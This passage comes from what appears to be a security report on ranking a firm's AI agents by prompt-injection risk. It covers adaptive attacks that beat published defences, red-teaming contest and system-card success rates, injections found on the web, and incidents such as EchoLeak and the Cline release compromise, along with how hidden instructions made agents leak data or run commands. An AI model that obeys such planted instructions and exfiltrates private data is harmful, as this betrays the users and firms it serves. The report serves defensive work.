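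Deterministic controls produce the strongest correlation between attempts, because a gap in a software rule is there every time. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested a small open model on 13 tasks, with software checking the details of each tool call. It measured attack success on each task and calculated the effect of retrying with the best type of attack. The overall success rate was 23% after both one attempt and ten, as it would be if three tasks were completely exposed and ten completely protected. With only a warning in the prompt, the rate rose from 77% after one attempt to 85% after ten. These attacks used fixed wording, so the results don't show how well an attacker who adapted to the software would do.

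Correlation can eliminate the support agent's lead over the payroll agent, but can't reverse it while p and D are the same for both, because fifty attempts are at least as likely to include a success as one.

### Attackers' choice of targets

The formula treats n and D as separate numbers, although attackers tend to put more effort into agents that are worth more to them. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the freedom agents need to be useful is what makes them targets. Microsoft regards coordinator agents, which direct other agents, as especially attractive targets. An attacker who takes over a coordinator can affect every agent under it, and some coordinators also deal directly with customers.

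In the example, the support agent and the public bot each receive fifty hostile items, but a thief has far more to gain from the support agent. This probably strengthens the case for putting agents with both untrusted input and sensitive access first. If the bot received ten serious attempts a year and the support agent 200, the bot's expected loss would be about $900 and the support agent's about $982,000.

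An attacker may still find the bot useful for practising attacks. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks also work on other models. If the firm's two customer-facing agents run on the same model, an injection refined against the bot may work even more often against the support agent. Losses at different agents may then come in the same year, which makes the firm's worst years worse without changing the average loss for each agent.

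Attackers who want salary data have an incentive to find a way into the sources a payroll agent reads. Text from inside a firm can be malicious if someone has taken over an employee's account or an outsider's words have been copied into an internal system. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tests injections in a team chat channel, a wiki page, an issue ticket and a code review comment, all of which a firm might class as internal. McKerchar adds an agent's saved memory, messages from other agents and shared databases.

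Suppose the support agent writes comments in a table of staff bonuses, and the payroll agent reads that table every month. A customer's email could then influence the payroll agent, making it a combined agent even though nobody had changed its settings and the firm's records still listed it as access-only. With one hostile comment a month, n is 12 and the payroll agent's expected loss rises from $20,000 to about $215,000. With fifty hostile comments a year, its expected loss equals the support agent's.

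Microsoft also warns that theft through an internal agent may blend in with the agent's normal activity, which makes it harder to detect than direct access to a database. If nobody notices the theft for several months, D may be larger than the firm assumed.

### Differences in damage within a class

The classes separate agents with sensitive access from those without it, but they don't measure how much harm that access allows. To measure this, Aljumaily and colleagues rated the severity of actions out of 10, giving 3 to writing a file, 5 to sending an email and 10 to sending out confidential data. They then simulated a model that obeyed every injection. When the software's only restriction was a list of approved tools, attacks succeeded in 92% of episodes and the average harm was 7.08. When the software limited each tool to what the current task required, the figures fell to 23% and 0.69.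 Attacks succeeded a quarter as often, but average harm fell to about a tenth because the remaining attacks could only use low-severity tools. The severity scores were the researchers' assumptions, so the exact ratio matters less than the finding that success and harm can change by very different amounts.

An access-only agent can come ahead of a combined one if its failure would do more damage. Suppose the invented firm also has a showroom agent that reads customers' email and books visits. It is a combined agent because it can also see the names and telephone numbers in one showroom's diary, but a leak would cost only about $20,000. With fifty hostile emails a year and p at 0.02, its expected loss is about $12,700. The payroll agent's is $20,000, so it should come first even though it reads nothing from outside the firm.

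In this example, an access-only agent ranks above a combined one when it could do about 32 times as much damage. The threshold depends on p, but under the formula's assumptions it cannot exceed 50, the ratio of hostile items. Salary records for a whole company could easily be worth fifty times as much as one showroom's diary. To rank above the support agent, an access-only agent would need a potential loss of about $32 million. That might be realistic for an agent that administers all of the firm's servers, but not for most internal tools.

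The threshold would also move if p differed between agents. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical desktop without safeguards. Two combined agents running on the same model can therefore face very different risks.

A firm can rarely estimate any of these numbers precisely. McKerchar points out that the best-known attacks are still mostly research demonstrations, so there are few past losses to estimate n from. The dollar amounts are therefore poor forecasts, but a firm can still compare them to decide which agents to secure first. It should start with its combined agents, and move an access-only agent ahead of one of them if the difference in possible damage outweighs the difference in exposure. A payroll agent that could do twice as much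 damage as a support agent should normally wait, but one that could do a hundred times as much should probably come first.

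## How often attacks succeed, and what incidents show

The comparison between the payroll agent and the support agent assumed that each hostile item had a 2% chance of success. Published tests have produced rates from below 0.1% to above 95%. Much of this spread comes from differences in test methods. Some testers let the attacker revise an attack after it failed, some counted many attempts as one result, and some switched off the developer's safeguards, such as classifiers that scan what the agent reads.

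### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed set of attacks that worked on older models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that such tests are misleading because a real attacker can study a defence and adapt the attack to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each of 12 published defences with the method they thought most likely to beat it.

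Their methods all repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one came to working, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal values to estimate which changes of wording would help. The researchers considered these still unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it according to how well they work.
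- Search methods keep a pool of attacks and have a language model vary the promising ones.
- Human red-teaming relies on people to invent and refine attacks. More than 500 took part in an online contest.

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

The firm might try two of the defences on its support agent: Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search method succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Contestants also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and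 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. One attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the model treated the malicious action as part of carrying out that request.

A firm that relied on the 1% figure would badly underestimate a determined attacker. The search method reached 95% only after many rounds of trial and revision, so that figure isn't the chance that any single email succeeds.

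The study has other limits as a guide to the firm's risk. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some settings, access to the model's internals, which a customer sending email would not have. They tested whether each defence could be beaten but did not measure how much effort it took. Some of the 12 defences address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output for themselves, so not every result concerns prompt injection. The researchers also tested each defence alone, while a careful firm would combine several. All 12 depend on how a model behaves, whether the agent's own model or a second one that checks its input, so the results don't apply to deterministic controls such as a refund limit in the payment system.

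### The 2025 red-teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest, which the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, each with a policy that the attacker had to make the agent break. In one, a user persuaded an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records. AI judges gave the first verdict on each attempt, and human experts handled appeals.

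Contest participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers report a higher overall rate, 12.7%, because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. Every model broke its policy at least once for every behaviour the contest targeted.

Success depended heavily on how the hostile text reached the model.

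| Type of violation | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The public bot mainly faces direct injection, because visitors type to it, while the support agent faces indirect injection, because it fetches its email with a tool. If the same gap held at the firm, a hostile item would be more likely to succeed against the support agent than against the bot, which would strengthen the case for securing the support agent first. But the comparison wasn't controlled. Participants chose their own methods and may have used indirect injection mostly in scenarios where it worked well.

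The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one query per behaviour, the models broke policy for between 20% and 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, most models broke policy for close to 100%. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. Still, they show that an attacker can succeed by replaying other people's attacks, which takes no skill.

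*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that bigger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Developers have since improved robustness by training for it directly. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Claude models scored so close to perfect on the 2025 benchmark that a harder one replaced it. The contest's success rates are therefore out of date for the best current models, but they are still relevant to firms running models from early 2025.

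### Results from 2026 system cards

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. The cards published in 2026 report much lower attack success rates than the 2025 contest, but they use several tests that are easy to confuse. In the table, "Gray Swan" is the newer benchmark, and a dash means no rate is listed.

| Model | Test | Safeguards | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
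| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a graphical desktop | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical desktop | On | – | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Web browsing | Off | 31.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing | On | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Not specified | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Not specified | 3.77% | – |
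| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | Not specified | – | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Not specified | 0.21% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | On | – | 8.5% within 15 |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, those for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's card, as quoted in Schneier on Security. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also gives the earlier results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

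Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, so the rates for Opus 5 are a reasonable guide to the newer model on the same tests. However, Anthropic also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

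Opus 5's single-attempt attack success rate of 0.2% is a tenth of the 2% assumed for the hypothetical firm. A firm may not want to pay for the strongest model to answer routine email, so the security of cheaper models matters too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in resisting such attacks with Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

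**Safeguards.** A low attack success rate can depend heavily on safeguards around the model. In browsing tests of Opus 4.8 with thinking mode on, in which the model reasons at length before acting, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. With safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. Safeguards had a much smaller effect for Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop, where they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

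A firm that builds its own harness around a model should therefore check which safeguards come with the model. If the support agent runs without the safeguards the developer used in its test, the attack success rate measured with safeguards off is more relevant, though that rate may come from a setting unlike a support mailbox.

**Differences between tests.** Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable, although both come from Gray Swan tests that allow 15 attempts. TechFeed describes Anthropic's version as having 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, while OpenAI's has 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so OpenAI's set was evidently harder for Sol and may have been harder for Astra as well. Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than Astra does, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

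Different tests can also rank the same models differently on safety. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's indirect injection results for all three versions of GPT-5.6. Sol, the most capable, did worst at 3.77%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. But in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, Sol was the most robust of the three.

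OpenAI tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train them, so a good score partly reflects practice against the same kind of attacker. Astra's attack success rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's on this test, but about one-third of Sol's on the Gray Swan benchmark, which an outside company developed. The two tests differ in other ways, including the number of attempts, but it is safer to plan around the smaller improvement.

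The Gray Swan benchmark replays attacks that people wrote earlier, often for other models, which is the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues criticised. Attackers who could adapt, as in *BrowseSafe++* and the Google DeepMind study of agent swarms, succeeded far more often against current models. The system-card rates are probably closest to the risk from an attacker who copies known tricks and makes a few attempts.

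Indirect injection also still succeeds more often than direct injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and its failure rate against indirect attacks was about 75 times as high. TechRepublic cautions that these percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

### Hostile text on the public web

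Google tried to find out how often real websites carry injections, in a study published in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion web pages. They filtered the pages in three stages:

1. Software looked for phrases common in injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
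3. People reviewed the results.

The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to explain them, and a simple text search cannot distinguish these quotations from attacks.

Most of the genuine injections had aims other than theft. Some were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to their summaries or promote their business over competitors. Some wanted to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands meant to delete the files on a user's machine. It judged these attacks unsophisticated and found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had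 published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the number of injections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would roughly triple in a year. But Google did not give the underlying counts, and a 32% increase in a small number of amateur attempts may add little danger. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

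The study also misses a lot, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, and the first filter finds only wording the researchers already knew to look for. The bigger gap for the hypothetical firm is email, because its support agent never browses the web. An attacker who wanted a refund would email the agent directly, and a web archive would have no record of it. The firm would learn more about its own exposure by searching its support mailbox in the same way.

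Other researchers are now also measuring injections on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a report that the security company Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026), published at the end of April, studies how common injections are, which techniques they use and what the people who write them want.

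### Four incidents

Security researchers have also shown that injections work against widely used products, and in at least one case a real attack followed. All four agents below took in untrusted input and had sensitive access.

| Case | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email from any sender | An employee's email, files and chats | Private data could reach the sender | Demonstration |
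| GitHub connector (2025) | Issues in a public repository | Private repositories | Private information appeared in public | Demonstration |
| Supabase connector (2025) | Customers' support tickets | An entire database | Secret tokens appeared in a ticket | Demonstration |
| Cline (2026) | The title of a public issue | Commands on a build machine | Users received an unauthorised release | Real attack |

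**EchoLeak.** Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that an attacker outside the company could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. A hidden instruction in the email made Copilot put private information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

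Microsoft had several defences, and the attack got past all of them. One was a classifier trained to spot injections. Another was a filter that removed links to outside sites but missed some ways of writing a link. A third was a deterministic control that let the browser load images only from approved addresses. It worked as specified, but the list of approved addresses was flawed because it included a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere on request. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that it knew of no affected customers.

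**The GitHub and Supabase connectors.** A tool server is a program that gives an agent tools for an outside service. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on GitHub's tool server. The researchers asked an agent to review the open issues in a public repository, and a malicious issue made the agent copy personal details from a private repository into a public pull request. Willison used this attack as an example of the lethal trifecta.

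The Supabase demonstration is closer to the hypothetical firm. Supabase hosts databases, and its tool server lets a coding agent query them. In mid-2025, researchers at another security company, General Analysis, built a mock customer support system. An attacker posing as a customer submitted a ticket containing instructions for a coding agent. A developer later asked their agent to show the latest tickets. The agent read the malicious ticket, looked up a table of secret tokens and wrote them into the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

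The support staff in this mock system could not have leaked the tokens, because the database's access rules kept them out of that table. The developer's agent connected with an administrator's credential that bypassed those rules. With read-only access, it could not have written the tokens into the ticket. The same could happen at the hypothetical firm even if it secured its support agent perfectly, because other agents could still read customers' words in the ticket database.

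**Cline** is an open-source coding assistant. Its maintainers used an AI agent to sort the issues on its public GitHub page, where anyone with a GitHub account could file one. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in an issue's title could make the agent run commands on the machine it ran on. That machine shared stored files with the process that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could therefore steal the credentials for releasing software in Cline's name by planting a file that the publishing process would later use.

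Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after which the maintainers quickly removed the agent. But one of the exposed credentials still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed the OpenClaw agent on users' computers. People downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so it was available. Khan concluded that somebody had found his test material and used the same route to obtain the credential. The harm was modest because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have distributed something far worse.

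Nobody had given the publishing credentials to the agent that sorted bug reports. It could reach them only because of the commands it could run and the files its machine shared with another process, a case of what Goel calls ambient authority. A reviewer could easily have put this agent in the input-only class, because sorting bug reports sounds harmless.

### What the incidents cannot prove

These cases show that an outsider's text can cause serious harm through an agent that combines untrusted input with sensitive access, including in products with millions of users. We can't tell from them how much more often harm occurs through these agents than through others.

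Researchers choose their targets, which is part of the difficulty. Aim Security, Invariant Labs and General Analysis all sold AI security products, and a demonstration that leaks private data attracts more attention than one that makes a public bot say something silly. Researchers looking for a striking result will pick agents that read strangers' text and hold valuable data. The definition of a combined agent has a similar effect. A seriously harmful injection usually needs both untrusted input and sensitive access, so any list of such cases will consist almost entirely of combined agents, however rare the attacks are.

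The number of agents in each class is also unknown, so incident counts alone can't show whether combined agents have more incidents per agent. Suppose researchers had recorded 20 incidents, 18 of them involving combined agents. If 30% of all agents were combined, the average combined agent would have had 21 times as many incidents as the average agent in the other classes. If 90% were combined, the two rates would be the same.

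Incident reports may also miss some cases. If the payroll agent leaked salaries because someone had misused an employee's account, the firm might record a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and the case would never appear on a list of AI incidents. Lists of injections also leave out the 2026 cases in which agents exceeded their scope without an outside attacker. A successful theft through a support agent may look like an ordinary reply to a customer, so some real attacks on combined agents have probably gone unnoticed.

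The main reason to put combined agents first is therefore how the attack works, and the incidents are evidence that it works outside the laboratory. To compare the four classes fairly, someone would have to attack agents from each with the same effort and record the damage. The hypothetical firm could do this on a small scale with its sixty agents, once it had classified them.

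## How a real agent is placed in a class

The two questions take only minutes to answer once somebody knows what an agent reads and what it can do. That information is usually spread across settings pages, credentials and the memories of the people who built the agent. A reviewer at the hypothetical firm could collect it in five steps:

1. Find the agents.
2. List every input and tool that each agent has.
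3. Label each tool by what it brings in, reads, changes or sends.
4. Combine the labels to give the agent a provisional class.
5. Trace indirect routes through memory, other agents and shared files, and correct the class if they add anything.

### Finding the agents

If the firm arrived at its count of sixty agents by asking its departments, the count is probably too low. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), a report from the security company Adversa AI, warns that staff adopt far more agents on their own than organisations realise. A developer who pays for a coding agent with a personal card bypasses the purchasing department, so the agent appears on no central list.

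The recommended record for each agent lists the systems it logs in to, whether it uses an employee's identity or its own account, the data it can query or write to, its connectors, where it can send data, and how much it does without approval.

Some platforms keep part of this record automatically. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which lets employees build agents with little or no code, has an inventory that lists agents with their owners and usage. Microsoft also publishes ready-made searches for ten common risks in these agents, and several of these searches help answer the two questions.

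| The search finds agents that | What this suggests about the class |
|---|---|
| Require no authentication | Anyone with the link can write to the agent, so it may have untrusted input |
| Run with their maker's credentials | Every user can draw on the maker's access to data and systems |
| Contain passwords or keys in their settings | The agent may reach whatever those credentials open |
| Send email to recipients the model chooses | An attacker could use the agent to send data out |
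| Make web requests to unusual destinations | The agent may bring in outside text, send data out, or both |

Other searches find agents that nobody has used for 30 days and agents whose owners have left the company. The firm should classify these too, because people can still call a published agent that its maker has forgotten.

Microsoft describes a help desk agent that a member of a support team might build. The maker connects it to a customer database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and turns off authentication because only colleagues are supposed to use the agent. Microsoft finds more than half of its ten risks in this design. Anyone who obtains the link can type instructions to an agent that reads customer records, so it is a combined agent, although its maker would probably have called it access-only.

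These searches cover only Copilot Studio agents, and an agent can be combined even when its settings contain no mistakes. Security questionnaires may not help much either. The seven questions in Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* cover safeguards such as logging, human oversight and testing, but not what an agent reads or which tools it has, so a firm could answer yes to all of them without learning the agent's class.

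### Labelling the support agent's tools

The support agent has four tools. Each can have any of four labels.

| Tool | Brings in outside text | Reads private data | Changes something important | Sends information out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open a customer record | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Issue a refund | No | No | Yes | No |
| Send a reply | No | No | No | Yes |

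An agent takes on the labels of all its tools. A label for outside text means the agent has untrusted input, and a label for private data or important changes means it has sensitive access. The support agent has both, so it belongs in the combined class. A tool that sends messages counts as sensitive access if messages in the firm's name could do serious harm. It also provides the external channel in Willison's trifecta and Meta's rule. Some agents receive text without using a tool, as the public bot does when a visitor types a question, so the reviewer should give each such input its own row.

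The customer record tool brings in outside text because the record includes delivery instructions that customers type on the firm's website. If the firm took away the mailbox and had staff give the agent order numbers, an attacker could still reach the agent through those instructions.

A reviewer should base each label on what the tool's credentials allow, not on the tool's name. A tool called "Open a customer record" may log in to the database with an account that can read every table. The Supabase demonstration depended on a credential of this kind.

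### Labels that come with the tools

Labelling would be quicker if every tool came with reliable labels. The Model Context Protocol standard offers four labels, called hints, and a tool server's author can set each one to true or false (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | What it indicates when true | What software should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | The tool may change things |
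| destructiveHint | A change may delete or overwrite something | It may |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | Repeating it may not be safe |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | It does |

The open-world hint helps identify tools that bring in outside text, and the read-only and destructive hints help identify tools that change things. None of the four hints marks private data. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, which was one of five proposals open when the post appeared in March 2026.

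Few tools have these hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that 325 of 1,856 tools, or about 18%, used the annotations field. In principle, the cautious defaults make up for this, but a reviewer who applied them to the other 82% would treat nearly every tool as destructive and open to outsiders, which would be safe but wouldn't help sort the agents.

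The hints also depend on the honesty of whoever runs the server. Somebody can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the standard requires software to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The firm can use hints from servers that its own engineers maintain, but the reviewer needs other evidence for a server that an employee downloaded from the internet. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes one way to get this evidence, which is to run the tool in a sandbox and check whether data from outside sources appears in the text that the model would receive.

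### A count of 12,230 tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, labelled tools on a much larger scale. Their study, originally titled *Mind Your Server*, covered 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. They worked in three stages:

1. A program collected each tool's name, description and list of parameters.
2. A language model read these and decided whether the tool could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three people checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote.
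3. A second program ran the tools that seemed to have one of these capabilities, using planted secrets and test pages where possible. Reviewers then checked the logs to see whether each tool had really done it.

The descriptions suggested that 5,666 tools had at least one of the capabilities. The tests confirmed 1,062.

| Capability | Confirmed tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 4.0% |
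| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% |
| Sends data out | 190 | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 8.7% |
| All three | 2 | Less than 0.1% |

The real shares are probably higher. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers found hard to obtain, and others needed complicated software or didn't run reliably. A tool that failed for these reasons may still work at a firm with the right account. The three categories also leave out tools that change things. A refund tool that neither reads private data nor sends text would get no label, although it could cost the hypothetical firm a lot of money.

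In the study, people took an average of 21 seconds per tool to check the language model's labels, so the support agent's four tools would take less than two minutes. Using the tools' descriptions, the model flagged 98% of those that reviewers considered risky, and about 86% of its flags were correct. The firm could therefore have a model label the tools first, as long as a person checked the labels. The reviewers did not always agree (their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect), so a second opinion would be useful for an agent near the boundary between classes.

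### Tracing indirect routes

Combining the labels on one agent's tools misses untrusted text and sensitive access that reach the agent by other routes. The result can be a toxic flow, which *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, by the security company Snyk, defines as a sequence of agent actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out. Every tool in the sequence may be working as its developer intended. Invariant Labs, Snyk's research division, points out that toxic flows can arise even when the firm trusts every tool, because the tools connect the agent to platforms where strangers can write.

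In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of toxic flow analysis, a method that builds a graph of the order in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether someone could use the tool to get data out. It then looks for dangerous paths through the graph and scores them. The analysis can use an agent's settings alone or add records of what the agent did in operation.

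Invariant Labs argues that a full analysis must consider every combination of tools. The number of combinations doubles with each tool, so the support agent's four tools have 16 and an agent with twenty tools has more than a million. Classifying an agent doesn't require examining them all, because adding a tool never removes a label. If the whole set of tools lacks untrusted input or sensitive access, every smaller set lacks it too. Examining combinations is more useful for finding which sequence of calls an attacker would use and where an engineer might interrupt it.

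The announcement gives no figures for how many toxic flows the program finds or misses. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls this analysis a primary technique for examining agents, but the consultancy rates it only "Assess", meaning it is worth exploring.

Scanning the tools on one machine would not reveal that a different agent had copied customers' words into a shared file. To find routes like this, the reviewer can draw a diagram of all the firm's agents and the places where they store information, and apply two rules:

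- Untrusted input spreads through writing and reading. If an agent with untrusted input writes to a file, database or memory, every agent that reads it has untrusted input too.
- Sensitive access spreads through requests. If one agent can ask another to use a tool, it has a share of that other agent's access.

The reviewer repeats both rules until no agent gains a label. For example, if the firm lets its public bot pass difficult questions to the support agent, a visitor could use the bot to ask that agent to open records or pay refunds. The support agent has tools for both, even though the bot has neither. The bot therefore moves from input-only to combined, unless software restricts what it can request.

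The same rules apply to sub-agents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a task. If the support agent gives a long attachment to a sub-agent and gets back a summary, the summary is still untrusted input, because the sub-agent may have repeated an attacker's instruction from the attachment.

The diagram should also include ordinary software. Tessl describes an attack, disclosed by the security company Zenity Labs, in which a customer submits a ticket to a public support portal. The portal copies the ticket into Jira, a program that teams use to track work, and a developer's coding agent reads it there. No agent carries the text from the portal to Jira, so a diagram showing only agents would omit this route.

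### When the payroll agent gets web search

The payroll agent begins as access-only. Suppose an accountant wants it to look up current tax thresholds, and an administrator gives it a web-search tool. The tool brings in text from any site that appears in the results. This one settings change moves the agent into the combined class, because it now has untrusted input as well as sensitive access.

The search tool appears only to read, but it may also let the agent send data out. If the tool can open any web address that the model writes, an attacker could publish a page about tax thresholds with a hidden instruction to open an address on the attacker's site with the finance director's salary at the end. The request would change nothing at the firm, but the attacker's server would receive the salary as part of the address.

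Whether this works depends on details you can't tell from the tool's name. If the tool only sent search terms to one search company and returned short extracts, the salary would reach the search company but not the attacker. The agent would still have untrusted input, because strangers wrote the extracts.

An honest developer could mark either version as read-only, and some software skips the confirmation step for tools with that hint. The reviewer should also check the open-world hint and find out who can choose the address. For a related reason, the count of 190 sending tools by Zhao and colleagues is probably too low. Only 6 of the 487 tools that bring in outside text also counted as sending data out, though many of the others may be able to leak data in the addresses they request.

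Changing an agent can change its class, so the firm needs a way to notice changes. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a file that lists what an agent may do, modelled on a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. The file covers tools and permissions, data sources, memory, credentials, approval rules, links to other agents and logs. Software compares each new version of the file with the last one and reports the differences.

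Dutta and Moharir filled in the file for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval rule. The program found all 33 and identified each type correctly. This was an easy test because every change affected something the file records. The method depends on accurate declarations, so the payroll agent's web search would show up only if somebody had entered it. The firm could reduce this risk by generating the file from the agent's live settings.

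Their scoring is less reliable than their record of changes. Two scoring formulas ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only 46% of the agents. Seven of the 13 fell into a high-priority group for agents with considerable autonomy and powerful tools. This grouping isn't based on whether an agent reads untrusted content, so it would not replace the two questions.

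### Sources that mix trusted and untrusted text

The support agent's mailbox mixes private and hostile messages. Even if the firm labels each message separately, it can't safely trust mail from colleagues, because colleagues forward customers' messages and a familiar address shows at most which account sent an email, not who wrote the text in it.

A test by Zhao and colleagues shows that an attacker needs little else. They set a coding agent to run without asking for approval and gave it three tools from one Microsoft 365 server, for reading, listing and sending messages. When the agent read an email with hidden instructions, it listed older emails and sent them to the researchers' test address in 3 of 10 attempts. The reviewer should therefore give a mailbox tool both labels and not try to separate the messages.

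Internal documents are harder to judge because most of their text comes from staff. The release-notes formatter has neither untrusted input nor sensitive access as long as employees write every note. If they start quoting customers' bug reports, a customer can put text in front of the model, and the formatter becomes input-only. This matters little while it has no sensitive access. Neelou and colleagues warn of the same problem in databases, where rows, comments, column descriptions and dashboard text can carry instructions to an agent.

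One possible solution, which Meta suggests for an agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems, is to check who wrote each piece of text. Software would filter the agent's sources by author, and people would review material that the filter had wrongly blocked. The security commentator who raised the mailbox problem doubted that this would work for code, because most developers don't sign their changes cryptographically. Even a perfect record of authors would miss a stranger's text pasted in by an employee, because the system would record the employee as its author.

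A practical rule is to count a source as untrusted if outside text enters it in the normal course of work. Counting every possible route would put almost every agent with sensitive access in the combined class, since any employee might paste anything anywhere. Release notes that regularly quote customers would count as untrusted, but salary tables would not count merely because a thief might take over an employee's account. That risk is real, but it fits better in the estimate of how many hostile items reach an access-only agent each year.

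### Whole agents and single sessions

The labels so far cover everything an agent could do, whereas Meta's rule counts properties within a session, so the two approaches can put the same agent in different classes. Model Context Protocol calls risk "a property of the session" because users often mix tools from several servers, and a tool for searching email may be harmless or dangerous depending on what else is available.

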